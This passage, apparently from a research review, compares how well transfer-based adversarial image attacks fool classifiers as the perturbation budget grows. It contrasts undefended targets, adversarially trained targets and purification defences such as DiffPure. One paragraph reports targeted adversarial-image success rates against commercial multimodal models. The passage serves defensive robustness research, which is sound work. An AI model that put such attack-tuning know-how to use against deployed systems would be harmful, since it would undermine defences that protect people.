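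Replacing that surrogate with a strongly defended network of the same design reduced success far more. MI-FGSM's success on the undefended ResNet-50 fell from 51.6% to 16.0%, and Ghost's from 49.4% to 18.0%. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that a little adversarial training improves a surrogate but a lot of it makes the surrogate worse against ordinary convolutional targets. LGV was the exception, at 81.3%. Djilani and colleagues found that LGV's extra training had removed the surrogate's robustness. The saved versions had a robust accuracy of 0%, compared with an average of 51.5% for the networks that Ghost produced.

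### Attacks that query the target

RobustBlack also includes attacks that query the target while crafting the image. It runs one of them, BASES, with ten surrogates. Another, TREMBA, trains a generator of perturbations on four surrogates and then searches the generator's settings, using about 4,000 queries to the target per image.

| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 81.1% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
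| TREMBA | 89.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

LGV did about as well as TREMBA at ε = 4 without querying the target. The comparison favors LGV, though, because its surrogate is a near copy of the target, while TREMBA's four surrogates are VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. TREMBA's queries would probably give it more of an advantage if the target were less like LGV's surrogate.

The paper reports that the Square attack, which uses only queries and no surrogate, has a success rate of 79.04% on the undefended ResNet-50 and 16.06% on a defended one. It is unclear which ε the first figure is for. The second matches the defended result at ε = 4, so the first is probably also for ε = 4. But another passage mentions 79% after describing an increase to ε = 16 and a doubling of the queries. The 79.04% figure therefore can't be used reliably to compare success across values of ε.

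### One step or many

Early studies concluded that the simplest attacks transferred best. Kurakin and colleagues used several Inception networks to alter 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16, then tested each network's altered images on the others. One surrogate was an Inception v3 that used ELU, a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output). The targets in the table are two ordinary Inception v3 networks, trained from different random starting weights, and an Inception v4. As before, the transfer rate is calculated over only the images that fooled the surrogate, and the error rate over all 1,000.

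| Attack | Transfer rate: first v3, second v3, v4 | Error rate: first v3, second v3, v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56%, 58%, 52% | 53%, 55%, 50% |
| I-FGSM | 44%, 44%, 32% | 47%, 46%, 40% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 12%, 11%, 9% | 31%, 30%, 28% |

FGSM comes first in every column. Kurakin and colleagues recommended one-step attacks for black-box use and suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular weights. But much of FGSM's lead over I-FGSM comes from the filter. On the Inception v4 target, FGSM leads by 20 points in the transfer rate and 10 in the error rate. When the first ordinary Inception v3 attacked the second, FGSM led by 10 points in the transfer rate but only 1 in the error rate.

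The likely reason is that the filter selects different images for each attack. That surrogate misclassified 65% of all images under FGSM and 78% under I-FGSM. It misclassified about 22% without any attack, so the filter kept roughly 430 images for FGSM and 560 for I-FGSM. Images that a single step can push over the surrogate's boundary are probably close to the target's boundary too, so FGSM's transfer rate is averaged over easier images.

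Kurakin and colleagues also found that the transfer rate between two Inception v3 networks rose with ε for each attack they considered. Between ε = 8 and 16, the number of images that transferred grew by more than 20%, while the denominator of the transfer rate hardly changed. FGSM's transfer rate was 56% to 58% at ε = 16, so it must have been below about 49% at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a black-box attacker has an incentive to use a larger ε.

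In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reached a similar ranking on a much larger set of models. They tested 18 ImageNet classifiers in all 306 pairings of surrogate and target, using 1,000 random validation images and excluding those misclassified before the attack. They calculated success rates over all the adversarial images made on the surrogate, including those that failed to fool it. FGSM transferred at least as well as I-FGSM, and I-FGSM transferred better with fewer iterations. Both attacks transferred better as ε grew. The I-FGSM budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On the 0-to-1 scale in the paper's formulas, these correspond to about 26, 51 and 77 out of 255, so most of this evidence lies beyond ε = 32.

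Dong and colleagues had already shown in their 2017 paper that momentum could reverse the ranking. At ε = 16, MI-FGSM succeeded much more often than FGSM when attacks were transferred between two versions of Inception. Against ResNet-152, MI-FGSM's success rate also rose fastest as ε increased, which widened its lead.

Later researchers extended MI-FGSM into stronger iterative attacks, and extra iterations now generally help. When Djilani and colleagues ran five times as many iterations in RobustBlack, success rose from 88.8% to 93.8% for MI-FGSM and from 94.6% to 99.2% for DI-FGSM. The only part of the early view that still holds is that plain I-FGSM transfers poorly relative to its success on the surrogate.

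### Similar and dissimilar architectures

Kurakin and colleagues found that a new random initialization or a different activation function barely changed the target's resistance, while moving from Inception v3 to v4 cut I-FGSM's transfer rate from 44% to 32%. Su and colleagues found much larger differences between network families. At an ε of about 77, I-FGSM images transferred with nearly 100% success between DenseNets of different depths, and also within the ResNet and VGG families, but success on other families was often far lower. Raising ε to more than twice 32 therefore did not make up for a poorly matched surrogate, at least with I-FGSM.

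Unlike the other surrogates, the VGG networks produced images that transferred well to all the other models, perhaps because later networks built on their plain convolutional design. Images crafted on VGG-16 fooled Inception v2 easily, but those crafted on Inception v2 did much worse on VGG. Su and colleagues also found that resizing an image to fit the target's input could greatly reduce success, so they cropped or padded it instead. Such resizing may explain some of the apparent differences between architectures in other studies.

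The contrast is larger with vision transformers. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* reports results at ε = 16 for a ResNet-50 surrogate on the standard set of 1,000 ImageNet images, counting any wrong label as a success. At each step, its attack, PIA, averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image, each warped as if the camera had moved. PIA-Mix replaces about half of these warps with a transformation from another attack. OPS searches over many transformations, and the last row adds PIA's warps to its options.

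| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | ConViT | LeViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 84.4% | 53.0% | 21.1% | 13.7% | 22.0% | 19.1% |
| DI-FGSM | 97.0% | 76.1% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 32.4% | 29.8% |
| PIA-Mix | 99.9% | 98.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
| OPS with PIA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 94.4% | 93.8% |

The first two targets are convolutional, like the surrogate, and the other four are transformers or hybrids. With the same images, MI-FGSM's success ranged from 84.4% on DenseNet-121 to 13.7% on ConViT. The 13.7% includes ConViT's ordinary mistakes, so the attack itself caused fewer errors than that. Yet the strongest combination in the table fooled ConViT on 83.6% of images with no increase in ε. The low MI-FGSM figures therefore reflect the limits of that attack more than how much change a transformer can withstand.

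The improvement takes more computing time, about 6.4 seconds per image for OPS with PIA compared with just under 1 second for PIA-Mix on the same graphics card. Using four convolutional surrogates instead of one also raised PIA-Mix's success rate, from 64.5% to 80.1% on ViT and from 58.5% to 80.9% on ConViT.

These results call for some care because the paper reports two different success rates for what should be the same attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it gives PIA an average of 82.9% across eight models, including the surrogate itself, but elsewhere gives "MI-PIA" 63.2%. The paper describes PIA as already including MI-FGSM, so the two should be identical, though they may differ in the number of warped copies. Both rates are higher than MI-FGSM's average of 49.5%, but the second is higher by much less.

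### Growth with each doubling

*Season* (2026), which proposes an add-on refinement for existing attacks, reports average transfer success over eight target models at ε = 8 and 16. The attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach its limit at either setting. From a DenseNet-121 surrogate, doubling the budget raised MI-FGSM's average success by 14.5 points, while the refinement added 1.1 points at ε = 16. The refinement's largest gain among the reported ε = 16 results was 3.6 points, from a VGG-19 surrogate, which is still small compared with the effect of doubling the budget.

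The evidence on how the success of targeted attacks grows with ε comes from models that describe images in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a targeted attack on three commercial multimodal models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment covers all four budgets, using 100 image pairs and 300 iterations.

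The table lists the series that cover at least two budgets, plus some single results at ε = 16 for comparison. All the attacks are untargeted except the last.

| Source, images and what counts | Surrogate → target | Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues: 5,000 images, changed labels | WideResNet-50-2 → ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% | – |
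| same | same | DI-FGSM | 71.3% | 87.1% | 94.6% | – |
| same | same | UAP | 8.9% | 25.7% | 70.8% | – |
| *Season*: average success rate | DenseNet-121 → eight models | MI-FGSM | – | 53.2% | 67.7% | – |
| same | DenseNet-121 → eight models | DI-FGSM | – | 64.1% | 78.4% | – |
| same | GoogLeNet → eight models | MI-FGSM | – | 40.8% | 55.6% | – |
| same | GoogLeNet → eight models | DI-FGSM | – | 54.2% | 71.1% | – |
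| same | MobileNet-v2 → eight models | DI-FGSM | – | 61.5% | 77.4% | – |
| *Perspective-Invariant Attack*: 1,000 images, all errors | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | MI-FGSM | – | – | 84.4% | – |
| same | ResNet-50 → ViT | MI-FGSM | – | – | 21.1% | – |
| Kurakin and colleagues: filtered from 1,000 images | Inception v3 (ELU) → Inception v4 | FGSM | – | – | 52% | – |
| *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment*: 100 pairs, targeted | other models → three multimodal models | the paper's own | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

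Among the untargeted attacks, raising ε from 8 to 16 added 11.5 points for MI-FGSM on the closely matched ResNet-50, and 14.5 and 14.8 points to the averages over eight models. These gains differ only modestly, even though the success rates at ε = 8 were far apart. An average over very different targets is likely to grow slowly. Suppose success rises from 90% to 98% on four targets that resemble the surrogate and from 10% to 30% on the other four. The average then rises only from 50% to 64%, although the success rate on the second group has tripled.

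The first-order account from earlier suggests that if gradient alignment on a dissimilar target is a quarter of that on a similar one, every threshold budget is four times as large, and the success curve shifts by two doublings of ε. Success at ε = 16 on the dissimilar target would then equal success at ε = 4 on the similar one. MI-FGSM should therefore gain more on ViT than on ResNet-50 when the budget rises from 16 to 32, since it already fools ResNet-50 on nearly all the images. Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNette are consistent with this. With an ordinary surrogate, success on the MobileNetV2 target more than doubled with each doubling of ε from 4 to 16. But where alignment is close to zero or negative, a larger budget would not help, which may be why I-FGSM still transferred so poorly between model families at the much larger budgets that Su and colleagues used.

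The targeted success rate starts close to zero and rises by 24, 32 and 20 points with successive doublings of ε. From ε = 4 to 16, it rises by 56 points, while untargeted MI-FGSM gains 31 on ResNet-50. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly reports that another targeted attack had almost no success on any of the multimodal models at ε = 4 and much more at ε = 16. This fits the higher thresholds of targeted attacks, more of which fall within this range, whereas many untargeted thresholds are below 4.

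This comparison is loose because the two kinds of attack were tested on different models, with different surrogates and different definitions of success. For ordinary classifiers, Fan and colleagues found very low targeted success at ε = 16, which suggests that targeted MI-FGSM success can start to rise steeply only well above that value. A larger ε also does not make up for a weak method. When Su and colleagues ran one-step targeted FGSM directly on the model it was meant to fool, success stayed below 3% and fell as ε grew.

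The success of targeted attacks also depends heavily on the number of iterations. In the multimodal experiment, success at ε = 16 was 29.0% after 50 iterations, 48.7% after 100, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. Stopping at 50 iterations reduced success about as much as halving ε to 8 and running all 300. A targeted curve based on too few iterations would therefore understate success, and its steep part could appear at a larger ε than the attack needs.

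## Success from ε = 4 to ε = 32 on defended targets

Attacks need larger perturbations to reach the same success rate against adversarially trained models. MI-FGSM changed 57.8% of labels on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4. When Djilani and colleagues ran the same attack against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it changed 1.5% at ε = 4, 3.5% at ε = 8 and 10.5% at ε = 16.

### Nine defended networks

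Djilani and colleagues attacked nine defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using the same ordinary WideResNet-50-2 surrogate and again counting changed labels among 5,000 images. Three of the targets are ResNets with only standard adversarial training, and one is a small vision transformer (ViT-S) with convolutional first layers. Four come from Liu and colleagues, whose training method adds large-scale pretraining, heavy alteration of the training images and weight averaging. Two of those are ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design, and two are Swin transformers. The ninth target combines a defended network with an ordinary one.

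The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the targets. Cells with three figures give the rates at ε = 4, 8 and 16. TREMBA is the only black-box attack in the table that queries the target.

| Target | AutoAttack, white-box, ε = 4 | MI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | LGV | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 1.3 / 4.1 / 12.4 | 2.3 / 5.6 / 18.5 | 2.3 / 5.8 / 15.4 | 4.1 / 11.3 / 37.4 |
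| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 1.7 / 3.6 / 11.2 | 2.8 / 5.6 / 18.0 | 2.9 / 5.6 / 15.5 | 3.6 / 9.5 / 32.7 |
| ViT-S | 34.8 | 0.9 / 2.4 / 6.3 | 1.7 / 3.3 / 10.4 | 1.5 / 3.1 / 8.9 | 1.5 / 5.4 / 24.1 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 0.6 / 1.3 / 3.4 | 1.1 / 2.4 / 6.8 | 1.0 / 1.9 / 4.8 | 1.3 / 4.0 / 16.4 |

At ε = 4, the transfer attacks succeeded on 1.0% to 2.9% of images on the defended ResNet-50 and on 0.2% to 1.1% on Swin-L. One per cent is only 50 images, so small differences at this budget mean little. RobustBlack gives a second set of figures for the defended ResNet-50, in which LGV's success rate at ε = 4 is 1.3% instead of 2.9%.

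By ε = 16, the success rates on the four targets have spread apart, and MI-FGSM ranks the targets in the same order as AutoAttack. At ε = 4 the order differs, because ResNet-18 appears slightly harder to fool than ResNet-50. A test at the smallest budget can show that transfer attacks rarely work on defended networks, but it is too coarse to show which of two such networks is more robust.

The attacks also rank differently on defended targets. TI-FGSM was among the weakest attacks on the undefended ResNet-50, well behind MI-FGSM, but at ε = 16 it was the most successful transfer attack on each of the four targets above. It blurs its gradients, which makes its perturbations vary more smoothly across the image. This may help because adversarial training may remove much of a network's sensitivity to fine patterns but less of its sensitivity to broad ones.

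Running more iterations raises success much less than increasing ε does. At ε = 16, using five times as many iterations raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 only from 10.5% to 12.7%. On the strongest targets, extra iterations sometimes lowered success. VNI-FGSM fell from 6.6% to 5.7% on the large ConvNeXt, and Admix fell from 5.1% to 4.4% on Swin-L. Both attacks were probably overfitting to the ordinary surrogate and exploiting less of what it had in common with the target.

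TREMBA is the exception to the low scores. Djilani and colleagues attribute its relative success to knowledge shared by models trained on the same data. A simpler explanation is that it uses queries to learn what works on the target. BASES also queries the target, but only to reweight ordinary surrogates, and it reached 13.8% on the defended ResNet-50 at ε = 16. Doubling TREMBA's queries in the same setting raised its success from 32.7% to 37.8%. Djilani and colleagues call this gain negligible, but it is larger than any transfer attack gained from doubling its iterations.

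These low transfer rates make the networks look more robust than they are. At ε = 4, AutoAttack changed the defended ResNet-50's label on 43.8% of images and the query-only Square attack did so on about 16%, but the best transfer attack did so on fewer than 3%. Many images had adversarial examples within the budget, but attacks using the ordinary surrogate rarely found them.

### Why the curve rises late

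Adversarial training and a mismatched surrogate both raise the threshold ε\* = m / (a · ‖g‖₁). Adversarial training keeps the margin m large relative to the gradient norm ‖g‖₁, and an ordinary surrogate has a low alignment a.

To first order, a transferred perturbation of size ε does as much damage as a white-box perturbation of size a · ε, where a is the surrogate's alignment. Suppose a network resists perturbations up to its training budget of 4, and a is 0.1. A transferred perturbation at ε = 16 is then equivalent to a white-box perturbation of 1.6, well inside the network's training range. The attacker would need ε = 40 to match a white-box attack at 4, so the transfer curve doesn't change sharply when ε passes the training budget.

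The RobustBlack figures give a crude estimate of a. If white-box success grew in proportion to ε up to 4, and alignment were the same on every image, a would equal the transfer rate at ε = 4 divided by the AutoAttack rate. For MI-FGSM, that gives about 0.04 on the defended ResNet-50 and 0.02 on Swin-L. Both estimates are probably too low, because adversarial training leaves few images very close to the decision boundary, so white-box success should rise slowly at first and then faster as ε grows.

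The same slow start would explain the shape of the transfer curves. On the undefended ResNet-50, MI-FGSM's success rate rose by 20 points between ε = 4 and 8 and by 11 between 8 and 16. On the defended one, it rose by 2 and 8 points over the same intervals. Most thresholds lie above 16, so the measured range covers only the early part of the curve.

RobustBlack has no tabulated results above ε = 16, but it concludes that much larger budgets do not make robustness collapse and that only TREMBA exceeds a 30% success rate. If MI-FGSM's success grew from ε = 16 to 32 by the same factor as from 8 to 16, it would reach about 35% on the defended ResNet-50 and 9% on Swin-L. These figures are extrapolations, and the fixed steps of these attacks are too short to test them.

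Older CIFAR-10 results cover larger budgets, with a better-matched surrogate. In the 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues took a PGD-trained network and a TRADES network and attacked each with I-FGSM images crafted on the other. Both networks were trained for ε = 8. The last column converts the median thresholds, the budgets at which accuracy falls to 50%, to pixel units.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 8 | ε at which accuracy is 50% |
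|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3% | 70.2% | 14.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 72.2% | 17.6 |

The PGD-trained network lost about 2.1 points of accuracy per unit of ε up to 8 and about 3.4 per unit from 8 to 14. For TRADES, the rates were 1.6 and 2.3. Accuracy fell faster beyond the training budget, but there was no sudden drop. Under white-box I-FGSM, the 50% points were 7.7 for the PGD-trained network and 9.4 for TRADES, so a transfer attacker with a defended surrogate needed a little under twice the white-box budget.

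### Matching the surrogate to the target

Dong and colleagues chose defended surrogates for that test because images from other models rarely fooled the two adversarially trained networks. This choice also made the undefended ResNet-56 look robust. It kept 70.3% accuracy at ε = 8, almost exactly as much as the PGD-trained network, although white-box I-FGSM reduced the ResNet-56 to 0%.

Djilani and colleagues tested this effect on ImageNet at ε = 4. They compared the ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with its strongly defended counterpart. For BASES and TREMBA, they compared the usual ensembles of ordinary models with defended surrogates that included Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first with ordinary surrogates and then with defended ones.

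| Target | MI-FGSM | Ghost | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.6 → 16.0 | 49.36 → 17.95 | 87.4 → 81.3 | 81.1 → 17.9 |
| ResNet-18, defended | 1.0 → 12.4 | 1.1 → 14.2 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 2.4 → 12.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 0.6 → 9.7 | 0.5 → 9.2 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 1.2 → 12.0 |
| Swin-L, defended | 0.5 → 8.9 | 0.53 → 8.16 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 1.3 → 12.6 |

The average gain across all eleven attacks and the four defended targets, including the mixed ensemble, was about 6.5 points. LGV gained almost nothing, because its extra training removes the surrogate's robustness.

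With the defended surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on 12.4% of images on ResNet-18 at ε = 4, a rate that required ε = 16 with an ordinary surrogate. On Swin-L, it succeeded on 8.9% at ε = 4 with the defended surrogate, but only 3.4% at ε = 16 with an ordinary one. The two ordinary surrogates differ in depth, so the comparison is approximate, but using the defended surrogate seems to have helped at least as much as a fourfold increase in ε. The crude estimate of alignment on Swin-L rises accordingly, from 0.02 to 0.34.

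Djilani and colleagues also measured gradient alignment more directly, by averaging the cosine similarity of the two loss gradients over 1,000 ImageNet images for every pair of models. Defended targets aligned better with defended surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the two networks differed greatly in architecture and size. Like Demontis and colleagues, they used unaltered images, so they measured alignment only at the start of the attack, but the budget here is small enough for the start to matter most.

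Their explanation is that adversarial training removes the weak spots that ordinary networks share. An attack on an ordinary surrogate keeps finding those spots, but an attack on a defended surrogate has to find weaknesses that survive adversarial training, and other defended networks are more likely to have the same ones.

They take the low maximum success rate, 12.6% for BASES on Swin-L, as a sign that a robust surrogate is not enough to defeat a strong defence. But even AutoAttack, with full access to Swin-L, reached only 26.0% at ε = 4, so BASES achieved nearly half that rate without seeing the target's gradients. They did not repeat the experiment at larger budgets, where a matched surrogate might have a larger advantage.

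### What knowing about the defence is worth

An attacker can match the surrogate to the target only by knowing, or guessing, whether the target is defended. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measures what that knowledge is worth, using nine attacks and 181 models, of which 18 serve as surrogates and the rest as targets. It uses ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on ImageNet, and counts every wrong label. Unlike many such studies, it also reports the error without an attack. These are its average error rates for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks on defended targets:

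| Dataset | Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | undefended | 6.0% | 85.6% | 29.8% |
| | defended | 12.3% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | undefended | 24.2% | 58.2% | 34.8% |
| | defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 36.4% |

On defended ImageNet targets, the attack added less than 2 points to the error rate with an ordinary surrogate, while the same attack added 8 points with a defended one. Averaged over all nine attacks, switching from ordinary to defended surrogates raised the added error from 1.7 to 4.2 points on ImageNet and from 2.5 to 9.0 on CIFAR-10. Two weak attacks, BIA and SSAH, were exceptions on ImageNet, and with some defended surrogates they slightly reduced the target's error.

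The study then treats the choice of models as a game. The attacker picks an ordinary or a defended surrogate, the defender picks an ordinary or a defended target, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. If both choose in secret, each should choose at random with fixed probabilities. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the defender should deploy an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and the attacker should use an ordinary surrogate 5.3% of the time, which gives an expected error of 36.07%. If the defender has to commit openly to one model, it should choose a defended one. The attacker then responds with a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%.

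Openness therefore leaves the defender 0.34 points worse off. It hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These amounts are much smaller than the benefit of matching because an attacker who knows nothing can assume that the target is defended. They are also close to the smallest differences the experiment can resolve. The game uses the defended surrogate of median robustness for each dataset. Replacing it with the most robust one changes the error rate VNI-FGSM causes on defended ImageNet targets from 36.41% to 36.05%, a difference as large as the supposed disadvantage of openness. The advice to deploy an undefended model occasionally also depends on counting mistakes on unattacked images, since undefended networks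 have an error rate 4 points lower before any attack. There is firmer evidence that benchmarks which use only ordinary surrogates understate what a transfer attacker can do to a defended model.

### Defended targets before 2025

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that one of the first large defended ImageNet networks, an Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, was less robust to transferred images than Kurakin and colleagues had expected when they trained it. At ε = 16, the network mislabelled 26.6% of images crafted on the network itself with a one-step attack, but 36.3% of images crafted with the same attack on an ordinary Inception v4. A higher error rate under transfer than under the white-box version of the same attack is a sign of gradient masking.

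Training had curved the network's loss surface sharply close to each image, which weakened the one-step attack without making the network robust. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial ones, crafted either on the current network or on one of a set of other networks that stayed fixed. The network being trained could not weaken the perturbations crafted on the fixed networks.

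They tested the result at ε = 16 with twenty combinations of attack and surrogate. None of the surrogates had been used in training. The table shows the highest error that any of these combinations caused.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| | one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| | ensemble adversarial, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 33.4% |
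| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| | one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| | ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

On the larger network, the worst attack added less than 7 points to the clean error. Tramèr and colleagues also say that smaller values of ε made little difference, which is unsurprising given the small effect at ε = 16. The defence was specific to transfer attacks, and iterative white-box attacks still broke these networks about as easily as they broke the earlier network.

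The test was also easier to withstand than it would be now, because its strongest transfer attack was FGSM and every surrogate was undefended. Later attacks did better. Djilani and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that combining translation-invariant gradients with random resizing succeeded about 60% of the time against the defended models of that period.

In the NIPS 2017 contest, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first of 70 entries in the opening round, keeping 95.3% accuracy averaged over all submitted attacks on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so later contestants could attack it with full access. Many of the attacks were weak, so average accuracy hid large differences in the worst case. The eventual winner, a denoising defence, also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks, while another entry, which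 randomly perturbed images before passing them to the published network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack.

In the 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues plotted transfer curves for eight ImageNet models, using 1,000 images and an ordinary ResNet-152 as surrogate. Three of the targets were adversarially trained, each for ε = 16. Four used an ordinary Inception v3 but first altered its input with JPEG compression, coarser pixel values, random resizing or another randomising step. The eighth was the same Inception v3 with no defence. The curves start at clean accuracies ranging from 49.0% to 78.0%, so the order of the models at a small ε partly reflects how accurate they were before the attack.

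MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM lowered accuracy more than FGSM and I-FGSM on these models, but not on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM overfits more easily on ImageNet's larger images. Another possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 surrogates were defended, while the ImageNet surrogate, ResNet-152, was not. An undefended surrogate also favours the adversarially trained networks over the input-transformation defences, because the network behind the JPEG step is an ordinary one that may share the surrogate's weaknesses. By later standards, the curves for the adversarially trained networks reflect a disadvantage for the attacker that a defended surrogate would have reduced.

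### A defended network mixed with an ordinary one

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and one way to recover it is to combine a defended network with an ordinary one. The ninth RobustBlack target does this with a ConvNeXtV2-L and a Swin-L. It ranks second on RobustBench, and in Djilani and colleagues' own tests AutoAttack succeeded on it slightly less often (25.5%) than on any other target. Against transfer attacks, it does less well relative to the other targets. The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks from ordinary surrogates at ε = 4, 8 and 16.

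| Target | MI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ensemble | 2.0 / 3.5 / 6.2 | 2.5 / 4.9 / 9.5 | 4.8 / 6.7 / 10.1 |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 1.7 / 3.6 / 11.2 | 1.7 / 4.5 / 14.2 | 2.8 / 5.1 / 13.8 |
| Swin-L | 0.6 / 1.3 / 3.4 | 0.6 / 1.7 / 5.3 | 1.3 / 2.2 / 4.8 |

At ε = 4, the ensemble was easier to fool than an adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 has far lower white-box robustness. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the ensemble's ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. They report that their findings about defences hold at larger budgets, but this comparison reverses by ε = 16, where all three attacks succeed more often on the ResNet-50. A plausible reason is that small perturbations are enough to fool the ordinary component on the images where its vote decides the label, while the remaining images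 depend on the defended component, which takes much larger perturbations to fool.

The ensemble's weakness also depends on the surrogate. With defended surrogates at ε = 4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.6% of images against the ensemble and 8.9% against Swin-L, while BASES succeeded on 11.8% and 12.6%, respectively. When the attacker expects a defence and uses these surrogates, including the ordinary network in the ensemble appears not to have reduced robustness to these two attacks. LGV still succeeded more often against the ensemble (4.9%) than against Swin-L (1.6%).

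### Purification

DiffPure is a purifier that uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences, including DiffPure and two other purifiers, against 23 transfer attacks at ε = 16. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that four ordinary networks all classified correctly. They found DiffPure vulnerable to transfer attacks with smooth perturbations, although its developers had claimed state-of-the-art white-box robustness.

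A denoiser can detect a speckled perturbation because neighbouring pixels in a photograph seldom differ in that way. A smooth perturbation looks more like shading or a faint shape, so a model trained to produce realistic pictures is less likely to remove it. The same ε limit applies to both, so at ε = 16 either one may change every pixel value by 16.

If the earlier white-box tests used the same budget, this result would suggest they were too weak. This is plausible for a purifier, because the attacker has to compute gradients through many random denoising steps. If those tests used a smaller ε, the two findings need not conflict, because DiffPure might remove most perturbations at ε = 4 and fail at ε = 16. Measuring how well smooth attacks transfer at each ε from 4 upwards would distinguish the two explanations.

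Zhao and colleagues conclude that defences may overfit to attacks like those used to develop them, and that the best attack on one kind of defence may not be the best on another. TI-FGSM's results in RobustBlack are consistent with this: with an ordinary surrogate, its smooth perturbations were the most successful on adversarially trained targets, but with a defended surrogate they did worse than MI-FGSM on Swin-L, by 6.8% to 8.9%. A defended network's gradients may already be smooth enough that further blurring only discards useful detail.

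## When success at a large budget counts

An error at ε = 16 or 32 counts as an adversarial success only if a person can still see the correct label, the crafted direction caused the error, and the change is small enough for the study's threat model. The second condition matters because any noise of that size causes some errors. A success rate alone doesn't show whether these conditions hold, and all three are less likely to hold as ε grows.

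### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, consider changes to CIFAR-10 pictures imperceptible at ε = 8. At ε = 16, some pictures look partly like another class while others look unchanged, and at ε = 32 an attack often changes the label a person would give. In one example, an attack at ε = 16 makes a frog look partly like a deer, so a classifier that answers "deer" is hardly making a mistake.

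Whether an attack changes the image's true label depends on the surrogate as well as the budget. Attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to make the image resemble the new class, while attacks on an ordinary network mostly leave its appearance unchanged. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a toy problem that has one feature closely tied to the label and many weakly related to it. An attack on an ordinary classifier can shift all the weak features slightly, because the classifier relies on them, but a robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attack has to alter what distinguishes the classes. Defended surrogates are therefore the most likely to change the true label at a large budget, though they also work much better than ordinary ones against defended targets.

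In the examples that Addepalli and colleagues show, low-contrast pictures stop matching their original label at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. Suppose an animal is 20 brightness levels darker than its background. An attacker who lightens the animal and darkens the background can narrow the gap by 2ε. That leaves 4 levels at ε = 8 and none at ε = 16. If the gap were 120 levels, 56 would remain at ε = 32.

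This evidence consists of example pictures and the toy model, with no count of the labels people gave. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) provides such a count at a smaller budget. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each labelled the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 test images that a strong defended network had mislabelled under AutoAttack at ε = 8. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. The other 727 images, 28% of the network's errors, were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

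So ε = 8 is not always harmless on CIFAR-10, although the count of 727 images probably overstates the problem for transfer attacks. The images came from white-box attacks on a very robust network, and such attacks are the most likely to change a picture's appearance. The validity rule was also applied only to the altered images, so some of them may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The 727 images make up 7% of the test set, and most pictures could still look unchanged at ε = 8, as Addepalli and colleagues say.

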